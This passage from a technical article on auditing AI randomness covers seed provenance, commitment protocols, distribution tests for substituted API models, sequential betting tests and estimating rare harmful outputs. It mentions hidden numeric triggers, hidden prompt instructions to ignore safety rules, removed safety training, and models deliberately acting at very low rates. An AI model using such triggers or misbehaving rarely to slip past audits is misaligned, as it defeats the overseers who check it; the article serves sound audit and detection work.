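Even with more data, tests of the raw bits can miss problems in the values the model derives from them. Dahiya and colleagues also tested whether the finished noise followed a bell curve. With 5,000 samples, the subtlest alteration passed at the threshold NIST recommends. Each test they tried caught different alterations, and none reliably caught them all. They recommend running several tests on about 100,000 samples, in the exact form the application uses. For the refund system, that means counting how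 often the supplied number falls below 0.01, because a generator could look fine over the whole range but be wrong at the bottom.

No test of this kind can detect that an insider knows the seed of an otherwise good generator. A famous precedent is Dual EC, a generator that NIST standardised in the 2000s and that the NSA had very likely designed with a backdoor.

So the auditor also has to find out who seeds the generator, and with what. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, looked up the answer for 13 machine-learning frameworks and libraries, and the defaults vary a good deal:

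- PyTorch normally takes its seed from the operating system, which collects unpredictable physical events such as the timing of keystrokes. On 32-bit Windows it uses the clock.
- Keras uses a fixed piece of text, "global_seed", unless the user changes it.
- JAX makes the user supply every seed, which is good for replay and leaves security entirely to the user.
- TensorFlow Privacy, whose purpose is to hide personal data behind random noise, seeds some of that noise from the clock.

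A seed taken from the clock is easy to guess. If an outsider knows the time to within ten seconds and the clock counts microseconds, only ten million seeds are possible, or about 23 bits. Only two of the 13 offered a cryptographic source, meaning one whose output nobody can feasibly predict, and neither used it for everything by default. None ran a full set of statistical tests on its generators. Their built-in checks mostly confirmed that the same seed gives the same output, which shows that replay works but little else.

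Prabhu and colleagues also built a defence called RNGGuard. It scans a library's source code for every function that draws random numbers, directly or through another function. When the program runs, it replaces the unsafe ones with versions that have a proper seed and, where privacy depends on the noise, a cryptographic generator. In a trial on PyTorch, this lengthened one round of ordinary training from 15 seconds to 22. In a second mode, which tests the numbers as the program draws them, the round took 132 seconds. Testing in parallel, and only every tenth sequence, reduced the slowdown to roughly twofold in a privacy-protected training run.

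The replacement mode looks like the more useful of the two for an audit. The live tests use samples of 100 and raise a warning when a result would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. They caught a planted fault in which a function returned flat instead of bell-shaped noise, but detecting the subtler alterations that Dahiya and colleagues made would take far larger samples. A perfect generator would also set off about ten false warnings in every 1,000 tests. The scan is useful in either mode because it lists for the auditor every place where chance enters. The list should cover training too, since tampering with random choices there can plant a backdoor.

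### Tracing a number to its origin

Sometimes the generator no longer exists and only its output remains, as with the seeds behind the US elliptic-curve standards. In October 2026, Anthropic traced those seeds to a generator initialised from a clock.

The standard described those curves as generated "verifiably at random", Valsorda notes, and in one sense they were. The procedure ran a seed through a *hash function*, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, and used the result to set the curve's parameters. Anybody could replay the calculation and confirm that the curve followed from the seed, but nobody outside the NSA knew where the seed had come from.

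Statistical tests could not have shown how the seeds were chosen, because a single 160-bit string looks much the same whether it came from dice, a hashed phrase or a long search for a weak curve. The most popular theory was that the seeds came from hashed phrases. According to a recollection that Anthropic quotes, Jerry Solinas of the NSA had used a message along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". People spent years trying to guess the wording.

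In fact, someone started a standard generator called drand48 from the computer's clock, took its output 20 bytes at a time, and tried each block as a seed until one gave a valid curve. In Valsorda's reconstruction, the generator for P-256, the most widely used curve, was started at a clock reading of 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, and the curve's seed is the 1,842nd block of output.

This settles the question because a match by luck is practically impossible. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. If we allow 10,000 blocks for each second, the search covers roughly $2^{39}$ candidates out of $2^{160}$ possible seeds. The chance that an unrelated seed would be among them is about one in $10^{36}$, and the search found several seeds.

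Only ten of the 21 valid seeds in the reconstruction became published curves, and Valsorda found no good reason for the other eleven to be missing. He suggests the original software may have had a bug that gave the wrong answer half the time. The missing seeds are no reason to return to the old suspicion, because his estimate of 30 bits of freedom already allows for skipped candidates.

Seeding from a clock, one of the bad practices that Prabhu and colleagues found in machine-learning software, lets outsiders guess the seed. But here the same weakness cleared the NSA of suspicion, because a dishonest chooser would also have had few values to pick from. When an auditor finds an unexplained seed in a log, she should ask for the procedure that produced it and try to reproduce the seed. If she succeeds, she can count how many other seeds the procedure would have allowed.

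### Committing before the draw

Cryptographers waited more than 25 years for that explanation. A *commitment* provides the evidence at the time of the draw. It is the digital version of a sealed envelope: the operator publishes a fingerprint of a secret value, which reveals nothing about the value but makes it infeasible to change it later. A refund company could decide one claim this way:

| Step | What happens | Example |
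|---|---|---|
| Commit | The operator picks a secret number from 0 to 99 and publishes a hash of it together with a long random *opening key*. | The secret is 37. |
| Add a public draw | Later, somebody else draws a number from 0 to 99 in public. | The draw is 63. |
| Combine | Everyone adds the two and keeps the remainder after dividing by 100. A remainder of 0 means review. | 37 + 63 = 100, remainder 0, so review. |
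| Open | The operator reveals the secret and the opening key. | 37 and the key |
| Recheck | Anyone recomputes the hash, the sum and the decision. | All three match the record. |

The opening key is needed because the secret has only 100 possible values. Without the key, anybody could hash all 100 and see which one matched.

With a secret of 37, exactly one public draw in 100 leads to a review. The same is true of any other secret, so the operator gains nothing by choosing hers cleverly. Similarly, if the secret is random, rigging the public draw achieves nothing as long as whoever rigs it doesn't know the secret. The result is therefore fair if either number is, but the operator must choose hers before the public draw. If she could choose after seeing the 63, she would pick 37 to have the claim reviewed and any other number to avoid a review.

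In practice the company would do this once a day with much longer numbers and use the combination as a seed. It could then compute each claim's number by hashing the seed with the claim number. The rules around the protocol need as much care as the arithmetic:

- **Timing.** Claims must be final before the public draw. After it, the operator can work out every result, even though nobody else can until she opens the commitment.
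- **Order.** If the program hands out numbers in sequence, an operator who knows that the third one means "review" can put a disliked customer third. Kroll and colleagues call this a way to "shop" for random values, and advise fixing the order in advance. Tying each number to the claim's own identifier also works, if nobody can change the identifier afterwards.
- **Refusal.** An operator who dislikes the result can claim to have lost the opening key. The protocol exposes the failure but can't force the envelope open, so the rules should make refusal costly, for instance by sending every claim from that day to review.

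Tipton's lottery lacked this recheck. If it had committed to its Geiger counter's readings and published them after each draw, a clean copy of the software run on those readings would have produced different winning numbers from his on the first rigged night.

### The visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues applied these tools to the US State Department's Diversity Visa Lottery, held every year for about 50,000 permanent-resident visas. The department groups applicants by country of birth, puts each group in random order and invites people from the top of each list, in numbers that depend on recent immigration.

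Outsiders could not check the draw, even by reading the code. The software appeared to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system and keep no record of them, so a second run would have given different winners. The department could not publish the entries, because many applicants don't want anyone to know they applied. Programming errors had already led it to announce incorrect results in the 2012 lottery. Some applicants suspected favouritism, and winners could face reprisals at home from people who believed the visa was a reward for secretly helping the United States.

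In the redesign, the department publishes two commitments before the draw, one to its source code and one to all the applications. The seed combines values from several sources. The department contributes a value that it fixed before applications opened, and a public ceremony or independent organisations contribute another. A hash of each person's application ties their result to that application, so officials can't pick winners by reordering the applications. Applicants could also add a number of their own on the form.

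Mixing sources protects against a flaw in any one of them. Physical draws can fail without any cheating, as in the 1969 US draft lottery, which favoured some birth months over others. Applicants who distrust the government can rely on the independent organisations' number, or on their own.

The department would publish a *zero-knowledge proof* so that the public could check the result without seeing the applications. This mathematical proof shows that the committed program, run on the committed entries, gives the announced winners, and it reveals nothing else about the entries. A court or an inspector could still demand the full files.

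Such a proof is practical for a program that shuffles lists, but not yet for a large language model. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. An AI operator can still commit to a hash of the weights, prompt and settings, then give an auditor confidential access to replay a sample.

None of this proves that every entry belongs to a real person. Officials could add fake applications before committing and later give a winning place to anyone they liked. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to methods from electronic voting. The refund company has a similar weakness, because a claim that staff leave off the list never enters the draw. The auditor has to compare the committed list with an independent record, such as receipts held by customers.

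### Drawing the number outside the model

All of these checks are easier if a short program makes the random choice instead of the model. The program draws the number, logs it and passes it to the model, which only has to follow it. An auditor can read the whole program. Gu and colleagues found that their agents did well when given a random number but badly when they had to invent one. Rounding also matters less, because there is normally one clearly right answer rather than a near-tie between tokens that the sampler resolves by chance. The auditor can check that answer with a single comparison.

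The supplied number can still act as a secret trigger. A number with six decimal places has a million possible values, and a model could contain a hidden rule that responds to a few of them. The refund model needs only a yes or no on whether to send the claim to review, so the trusted code should compare the number with 0.01 itself and pass on just that answer. This reduces the possible values from a million to two. Better still, the code can also send the selected claims to review itself, so the model can't skip them.

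When a task can't be reduced to a fixed rule, the model can set the probabilities and leave the random draw to code. For example, a model that plans security patrols may have to judge how much attention each server deserves on a given night. The model states its probabilities, say 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the code records them before drawing a number and picking the server. An auditor can then read and dispute the model's judgement, and neither the model nor its operator can adjust the probabilities after seeing the draw.

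## Testing whether outputs have the right distribution

Many operators don't record seeds or won't share them, so an auditor often can't replay a model's decisions. She can still collect outputs and check whether each kind comes up as often as it should. This takes much more data than checking a single decision against its random number, and the amount depends mainly on how small a deviation she wants to catch.

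### Why one output is not enough

Suppose a program should play rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each, and a faulty copy plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each. If an auditor sees a single move and it is rock, she learns almost nothing about which version she is testing, because both play rock often.

The *total variation distance* measures how far apart two such policies are. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the possible outputs $x$, it is

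$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

The total variation distance (TV) between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outputs in common. For the faulty program it is 0.067, because the program plays rock 40% of the time instead of 33.3%. If a fair coin toss decides whether the correct or the faulty program plays, the best guess from one move is right with probability only $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\mathrm{TV})$, or 53%.

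Taking one output from each of many prompts isn't always enough to show whether a system is choosing at random. If an auditor submits 10,000 different refund claims once each and the system sends 100 of them to review, it could be giving every claim a 1% chance of review, or it could be following a fixed rule that always selects those 100 claims and never the others. She has to submit some of the claims repeatedly to find out which.

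### Counting a few possible answers

An auditor who knows the intended probabilities can compare her counts with them using a *goodness-of-fit* test. If she has only a trusted copy of the model, she must also sample from the copy and run a *two-sample* test. Chance then affects both sets of counts, so with samples of equal size she needs about twice as many outputs from each source to detect the same difference.

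The usual goodness-of-fit test for a short list of outcomes is the *chi-squared test*. For each outcome, the auditor squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count. Here are 300 moves from a program that should play evenly:

| Move | Expected | Observed | Squared difference ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 100 | 120 | 4.00 |
| Paper | 100 | 95 | 0.25 |
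| Scissors | 100 | 85 | 2.25 |

The total is 6.5. With three outcomes, a fair program scores $s$ or more with probability of about $e^{-s/2}$. This probability, called the *p-value*, is 3.9% here. Many auditors reject a program when its p-value is below 5%. They would reject this one, but they would also reject one fair program in twenty.

A test's *power* is its chance of detecting a real deviation. The next table gives the number of moves needed for 80% power when a program plays rock too often and the other two moves too rarely by equal amounts. The excess probability of rock then equals the total variation distance from the intended distribution.

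| Probability of rock above one third | Moves needed |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | about 210 |
| 5 points | about 860 |
| 1 point | about 21,000 |
| 0.1 points | about 2.1 million |

Detecting a deviation one-tenth as large requires a sample a hundred times larger, because the chance error in a measured rate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. With 300 moves, the test would detect a five-point excess 36% of the time, so a pass at that size rules out only large deviations. The test also becomes unreliable when the expected count for an outcome falls below about five, and detecting behaviour too rare to appear in the sample requires different methods.

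Counts also don't show the order of moves, so a program that cycles through rock, paper, scissors for 300 moves scores a perfect zero. The auditor can catch it by applying the same test to pairs of moves. The 300 moves make 150 pairs, and a fair program should produce about 17 of each of the nine possible kinds. The cycle produces 50 each of three kinds and none of the other six. Its score is 300, while a fair program would exceed 15.5 only 5% of the time. But the auditor has to think of testing pairs, and a program with a longer pattern could pass that test too.

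Language models are so poor at choosing at random that counting their choices can identify them. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested services that resell access to other companies' models. They asked each service to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, and compared its choices with those of a trusted copy of the model. Five such prompts and 250 requests were usually enough to detect a substitute among 16 models, and an audit cost less than five cents on the four models they priced. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the idea to actions by counting how often an agent picks each of several equivalent tools. In Miao and colleagues' tests, however, a changed setting could also make the right model fail, so a failed test doesn't prove that the model was swapped.

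### Comparing free text

Two large samples of free-text answers may not share a single complete answer, because so many are possible. Llama 3 can choose from 128,256 tokens at each step, so a 250-token answer has more than $10^{1,200}$ possible forms. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore measures how similar the answers are instead of looking for identical ones.

They score similarity with a *kernel*, a function that takes two pieces of text and returns a number. The one that worked best counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. From these scores they estimate a distance called the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

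$$D = \text{average similarity within } A + \text{average similarity within } B - 2 \times \text{average similarity between } A \text{ and } B$$

Suppose the reference model answers "refund approved today" and "refund approved tomorrow", and the service under audit answers "claim accepted today" and "claim accepted tomorrow". If each word is a token, the two reference answers match at two positions, and so do the service's two answers. The four pairs with one answer from each group match at 1, 0, 0 and 1 positions, an average of 0.5. The distance is $2 + 2 - 2 \times 0.5 = 3$.

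To find out whether 3 is large, the auditor runs a *permutation test*. If both groups came from the same model, it wouldn't matter which answer carried which label, so she shuffles the labels and calculates the distance again. Four answers can be split into two pairs in three ways. The true split gives 3, pairing the answers by their last word gives 0, and the remaining split gives −3. The true split has the largest distance, but that would happen by chance one time in three, so four answers are too few to show that the groups differ. With hundreds of answers there are many more ways to shuffle the labels, and the auditor tries about a thousand of them at random.

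In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantised weights and *watermarks*, hidden statistical patterns that let a provider recognise its own text. It was much worse at detecting the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It could also detect a small amount of extra training, even when that training used computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

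They then audited commercial services in the summer of 2024. They tested 31 endpoints, each one a particular Llama model offered by a particular company, across nine companies. Eleven gave answers whose distribution differed from that of the weights Meta had published. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and on one of them the difference was about as large as that between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. No audit cost more than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed. The work was done at Stanford, and Together did not see it before publication.)

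Sample answers suggested that Perplexity's service was less varied than the original model. Checking answers at temperature zero could easily miss this fault, because it shows only the most likely token at each step, and a distribution can narrow without changing which token is most likely.

### When only some requests change

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried to defeat the test by mixing answers from the 8-bit and full-precision versions of two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test rejected the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would reject a service that used only the full-precision model. On smaller models, the test detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the 8-bit version.

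Tests lose power when a provider substitutes another model on only a fraction $q$ of requests. The total variation distance is then $q$ times what it would be under complete substitution, so the sample needed grows by a factor of roughly $1/q^2$. Detecting a 20% substitution therefore takes about 25 times as many answers as detecting a complete one, or 250 per prompt instead of ten.

The result on smaller models is harder to reconcile with Gao and colleagues, who found that their test was good at detecting 8-bit weights. Later experiments by Zhu and colleagues support the critics. Neither their own test, described next, nor the kernel test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral. It seems safer to treat the 77.4% as typical of larger changes than as a figure an auditor can count on.

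Cai and colleagues also warn about false alarms. They point to large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, and attribute these to different software. When they ran their own check with 100 prompts at temperature zero, no commercial service's answers exactly matched those of a local copy.

The test checks whether two distributions are equal, so it is right to reject when rounding or software differences make them unequal. But such a rejection doesn't show that the provider cheated. An auditor can reduce the risk of a false accusation by including several honest setups in her reference. Gao and colleagues did this in part by failing an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. This lowers the test's power, because a dishonest service then has more ways to pass.

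### One request per prompt

Sending the same prompt ten times has another drawback, which is that a provider can notice and serve the genuine model for those requests. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt once and doing the repetition on their own copy of the model:

1. The auditor sends an ordinary user prompt to the service and keeps the answer.
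2. She generates 100 answers to the same prompt with her trusted copy.
3. She scores all 101 answers by how surprising their tokens are to the trusted copy. (A token's rank is its place in the model's list of likely next tokens, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks.)
4. She records the share of reference answers that score below the service's answer, breaking ties at random.

If the service's answer scores higher than 37 of the 100, the result is 0.37. An honest service's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so results over many prompts should spread out evenly. The *Cramér–von Mises test* measures how far they are from an even spread. For example, a service that runs at too high a temperature gives surprising answers too often, so its results bunch near 1.

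With 100 requests per audit, the rank test beat the kernel test in most comparisons. Zhu and colleagues hid instructions in the service's prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules, and varied the share of requests that received them. Averaged over shares from 0% to 100%, the rank test's power was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for the kernel test.

The rank test was also less sensitive to formatting than the kernel test. One commercial service left out the space at the start of each answer from a Mistral model. This shifted every character by one place, so the kernel test found hardly any matches and rejected the service every time. After the experimenters restored the space, the kernel test rejected the service 21% of the time, close to the rank test's 19%.

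The rank test needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to audit a proprietary model. Zhu and colleagues also did not test it against a provider who knows the method and reroutes only the prompts likely to give unusual scores. If a service reports token probabilities along with its text, an auditor needs much less data. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests a single token at a time and compares average log probabilities. It could detect one step of extra training at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier tests.

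### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

All of these tests assume that the auditor fixes her sample size in advance. But someone who gets a p-value of 7% is tempted to collect a little more data and test again. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) gives the example of a clinical trial that finds nothing in its first 100 participants, recruits more, and then gets a significant result. The 5% error rate no longer holds, because each extra test adds another opportunity for a false alarm. With a standard test, checking after each of ten equal batches raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 19%.

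*Testing by betting* removes this problem. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that the system is honest, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. Her wealth at any point measures the evidence so far against the claim.

The auditor might suspect that the rule meant to send 1% of refund claims to review really sends 2%. Each time the system sends a claim to review, she multiplies her score by 0.02/0.01, or 2. Each time it doesn't, she multiplies by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is $0.01 \times 2 + 0.99 \times 0.98/0.99 = 1$, so she can't expect her score to grow. If it is 2%, her score tends to grow, and it passes 20 after roughly 800 claims.

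The figure of 20 comes from *Ville's inequality*. If $M$ is a score that never goes below zero, starts at 1 and has no tendency to rise when the system is honest, then

$$P(M \text{ ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$ the threshold is 20. Suppose we audit 1,000 honest systems, each starting with a score of 1, and freeze each score once it reaches 20. Every bet is fair, so the scores should total about 1,000 however long the audits run. If more than 50 systems typically reached 20, their scores alone would total more than 1,000. The auditor can therefore check the score after every claim and stop at any time, while keeping her chance of ever accusing an honest system at or below 5%.

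*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) uses this method to check bills. Providers charge by the token, but the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. A model may produce " Morocco" as one token, and a dishonest provider can bill it as three without changing the word the customer sees.

After each answer $i$, their auditor takes the number of tokens billed and subtracts an estimate of the average number the model would use to write that exact text. The difference, $E_i$, averages zero for an honest provider. The score is then

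$$M_i = M_{i-1}(1+\lambda E_i)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. For a small Llama model they used $\lambda = 0.07$. Two extra tokens then multiply the score by 1.14, and if every answer were padded by exactly two tokens and nothing else varied, the score would pass 20 after 23 answers. In simulations with several kinds of padding, the audit caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers. It accused none of the honest ones in 150 runs for each of three models, though each run stopped after 100 answers.

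The guarantee requires that $1+\lambda E_i$ never fall below zero for an honest provider. Artola Velasco and colleagues set $\lambda$ 10% below the largest value that met this condition for all 400 honest answers they examined. An honest answer with an unusually low token count could still break the condition, so the 5% limit depends partly on that calibration. The auditor also needs the model's token probabilities, but she can apply the test to old bills, including those a provider issued before it knew about the audit.

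Given enough data, a sequential test will reject a system over a harmless difference. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, deal with this by letting the auditor set a tolerance $\epsilon$. They divide each multiplier by $e^{\epsilon}$, so the score grows only if the behaviour has changed by more than the tolerance. They removed safety training from models and, with the tolerance at zero, tested whether the new versions' answers differed in toxicity from the originals'. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 answers, and false alarms stayed below 5%. A score that stays low may only mean that the auditor placed poor bets or stopped early.

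### How temperature and seed change a measured rate

An audit at the wrong temperature measures a different policy. Because the sampler divides every score by the temperature, a temperature of $T$ raises the odds between two tokens at $T=1$ to the power $1/T$. Suppose a model prefers a safe token to an unsafe one by 1,000 to 1 at $T=1$:

| Temperature | Odds for the safe token | Unsafe choices expected in 3,000 runs |
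|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 3 |
| 2 | about 32 to 1 | 92 |

An unannounced change of temperature can also look like a change of model. *API-TAIL* (2026), another test of commercial services, therefore estimates the temperature from the answers before checking whether they fit the claimed model.

Temperature usually has a smaller effect on whole answers. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, collected 100 answers to each prompt at each temperature and found that 5.5% were unsafe or otherwise failed at $T=0$, 6.8% at $T=0.7$ and 7.6% at $T=1$.

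An average can also hide large changes on individual prompts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, gave 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models and took 49 answers per request at each of 49 sampling settings. The share of harmful answers stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, because changes on individual requests roughly cancelled out. As the temperature rose, many requests that had often produced harmful answers did so less often, while others that had almost never produced them began to do so occasionally.

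Two temperature settings with the same average rate of harmful answers can carry very different risks when a user can try again. Suppose that at a low temperature a model always complies with two harmful requests out of ten and never with the other eight, while at a higher temperature it complies with each of the ten 20% of the time. The average is 20% at both temperatures. After 49 tries at each request, the user has harmful answers to two requests at the low temperature and almost certainly to all ten at the higher one. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise an earlier comparison of two attack methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%, because a request counted as a success for the first method if any of 392 answers was harmful, while the second method was allowed only one answer. An auditor should always state whether she is reporting the success rate for a single try or for repeated tries.

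Variation between seeds also makes a single answer less reliable. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model judged whether each answer refused, partly complied or fully complied. On average, the verdict differed between seeds for 7.8% of requests at $T=0$ and 19.4% at $T=1$. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single answer matched the majority verdict across five seeds 98.7% of the time at $T=0$ and 90.3% at $T=1$. These last two figures somewhat overstate agreement, because the single answer was itself one of the five.

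Full compliance was least common at $T=1$, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that the answers may have become less coherent, which would make the model less useful to an attacker but no more likely to refuse.

Some of the variation came from the judge. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer on all five seeds at $T=0$, yet the judge's verdicts differed on nine of them. The judge's errors can also shift the measured rate. If it flags 90% of harmful answers and 2% of harmless ones, a true rate of 1% is measured as $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.02 \times 99\%$, or about 2.9%. Before attributing a result to the model, the auditor should run the judge several times on the same answers and have people check a sample.

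### A key behind the right distribution

Even a perfect measurement of the distribution can fail to detect that a key, such as an account number, determines the outputs. A refund system that uses account numbers to pick which claims to review can still review new claims at exactly the intended rate. It then passes the chi-squared test, and the betting score has no tendency to rise.

Submitting the same claim repeatedly would expose that rule, but not a key in the seed. If a rock-paper-scissors program uses a good pseudorandom generator and an opponent has the seed, the moves still pass every test in this section. The total variation distance between the program's next move and an even choice is effectively zero for the auditor, but two thirds for the opponent, who knows the move in advance. Two thirds is the largest possible distance from an even choice among three moves.

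## Estimating behaviour too rare to appear in a sample

The refund company's specification allows the model to misapply its review rule in at most one claim in 10,000. Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 test claims, checks every decision against its random number and finds no mistakes. This is only weak evidence that the model meets the specification, because a model that makes five times as many mistakes as allowed would also make none in 22% of such tests.

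### How much a clean run proves

If a behaviour occurs with probability $p$ on each trial, one trial misses it with probability $1-p$, and $m$ independent trials all miss it with probability $(1-p)^m$. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^m \approx 1-e^{-mp}$$

When $p$ is 1 in 10,000, the behaviour has about a 26% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 trials. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 trials.

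The auditor can also use a clean run to estimate an upper limit on the rate $p$. Setting $(1-p)^m = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives $m\ln(1-p) \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, so $p \approx 3/m$. This is the *rule of three*, which lets her say with 95% confidence after $m$ clean trials that the rate is below $3/m$. Here, 95% confidence means that a system with a higher rate would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time.

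| Trials | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 behaviour | 95% limit on the rate if none appears |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 26% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 1 in 33,000 |

Her 3,000 clean claims therefore establish a limit ten times the permitted rate. A single mistake in $m$ claims raises the limit from $3/m$ to about $4.7/m$. To tolerate one mistake, an auditor should plan for about 47,000 claims from the start, since extending a test after a bad result raises its error rate. Models may also be able to misbehave this rarely on purpose, since *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that leading models can hold very low action rates when asked to.

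The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that each has the same probability of showing the behaviour. Unequal probabilities do little harm if the auditor draws her test claims at random from real traffic, because $p$ is then the average probability. Dependence between trials is more serious. If the server uses the same seed for every request, 3,000 runs of one prompt amount to a single trial, and the chance of finding the behaviour drops from 26% to 0.01%. Repeated runs also add nothing if the model always gets one claim in 10,000 wrong and never errs on the others. If the auditor then runs 30 different claims 100 times each, she has only a 0.3% chance of including a bad claim.

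### Rare prompts and rare draws

Let $q(x)$ be the probability that a single response to prompt $x$ shows the behaviour. The overall rate $p$ is the average of $q(x)$ over the prompts that users send. People often confuse the two, but very different models can have the same $p$.

Two models can both misbehave in 1 of 10,000 requests but spread that risk differently across prompts. The "evenly risky" model misbehaves with probability 1 in 10,000 on every prompt, so anyone who repeats any prompt 10,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. The "prompt-dependent" model always misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest. Repeating an ordinary prompt never reveals this misbehaviour, but someone who finds a bad prompt can trigger it every time. An auditor can examine the evenly risky model with a few prompts and many draws, but needs many different prompts for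 the prompt-dependent one. At temperature zero, apart from rounding effects, the probability of misbehaviour $q(x)$ is always 0 or 1, so misbehaviour is rare only if few prompts trigger it.

Many safety tests take a single answer per prompt, which hides small values of $q(x)$. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 plainly harmful requests with no tricks to get round the safety training. They compared one answer at temperature zero with 10,000 answers at temperature 1:

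| Model | Requests with a harmful answer at temperature zero | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of draws also affected which model looked safer. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B at first, but to more of them after 1,000 draws each.

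Some of the increase may come from errors by the model that judged the answers. With 10,000 draws per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would find a "harmful" answer to 63% of requests even if none existed. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge errs much less often than that, at least on Olmo's refusals. An auditor who reports rates this low should still have people read the flagged answers, which will be few enough to check by hand.

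### Drawing from a less safe version

Testing 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive. *Importance sampling* reduces the cost by drawing answers from a modified model that misbehaves more often, then correcting for the modification. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the real model gives answer $x$ to a certain prompt, and $Q(x)$ the probability that the less safe version gives it. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. After $k$ draws from the less safe version, the estimate is

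$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

The estimate weights each harmful answer $x$ from the less safe version by $P(x)/Q(x)$, where $P(x)$ is the real model's probability of giving that answer and $Q(x)$ is the less safe version's. An answer therefore counts for less than one if the less safe version is more likely to give it. The estimate is correct on average because the less safe version produces $x$ with probability $Q(x)$, and multiplying by the weight gives $P(x)$.

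Suppose a model can respond to a request with a refusal or with one of two harmful answers, and the auditor draws 500 answers from the less safe version:

| Answer | Real model | Less safe version | Weight | Draws | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.70 | – | 349 | 0 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.00008 | 0.20 | 0.0004 | 104 | 0.0416 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.00002 | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 47 | 0.0094 |

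The contributions add up to 0.051, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 0.000102, compared with a true value of 0.0001. Five hundred draws from the real model would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time, and matching the precision of this estimate would take nearly two million draws.

The method saves fewer samples on real text because the weights vary widely. If the less safe version makes each of 100 tokens just 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 130 times more likely, so a few answers with unusual weights can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore kept the less safe version close to the original. They measured the average difference in the network's internal activity between harmful and harmless requests, and subtracted part of that difference while the model wrote. They could also blend in the original model's probabilities at each token, or use the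 altered model only for the opening tokens and the original for the rest. They searched for the combination expected to give the steadiest estimates, using a tenth of the requests.

With this method, Angell and colleagues estimated rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and their estimates generally agreed with those from 10–20 times as many ordinary samples. The comparison excluded requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples had produced nothing harmful. The method also gave some much lower estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, which nobody could check by sampling.

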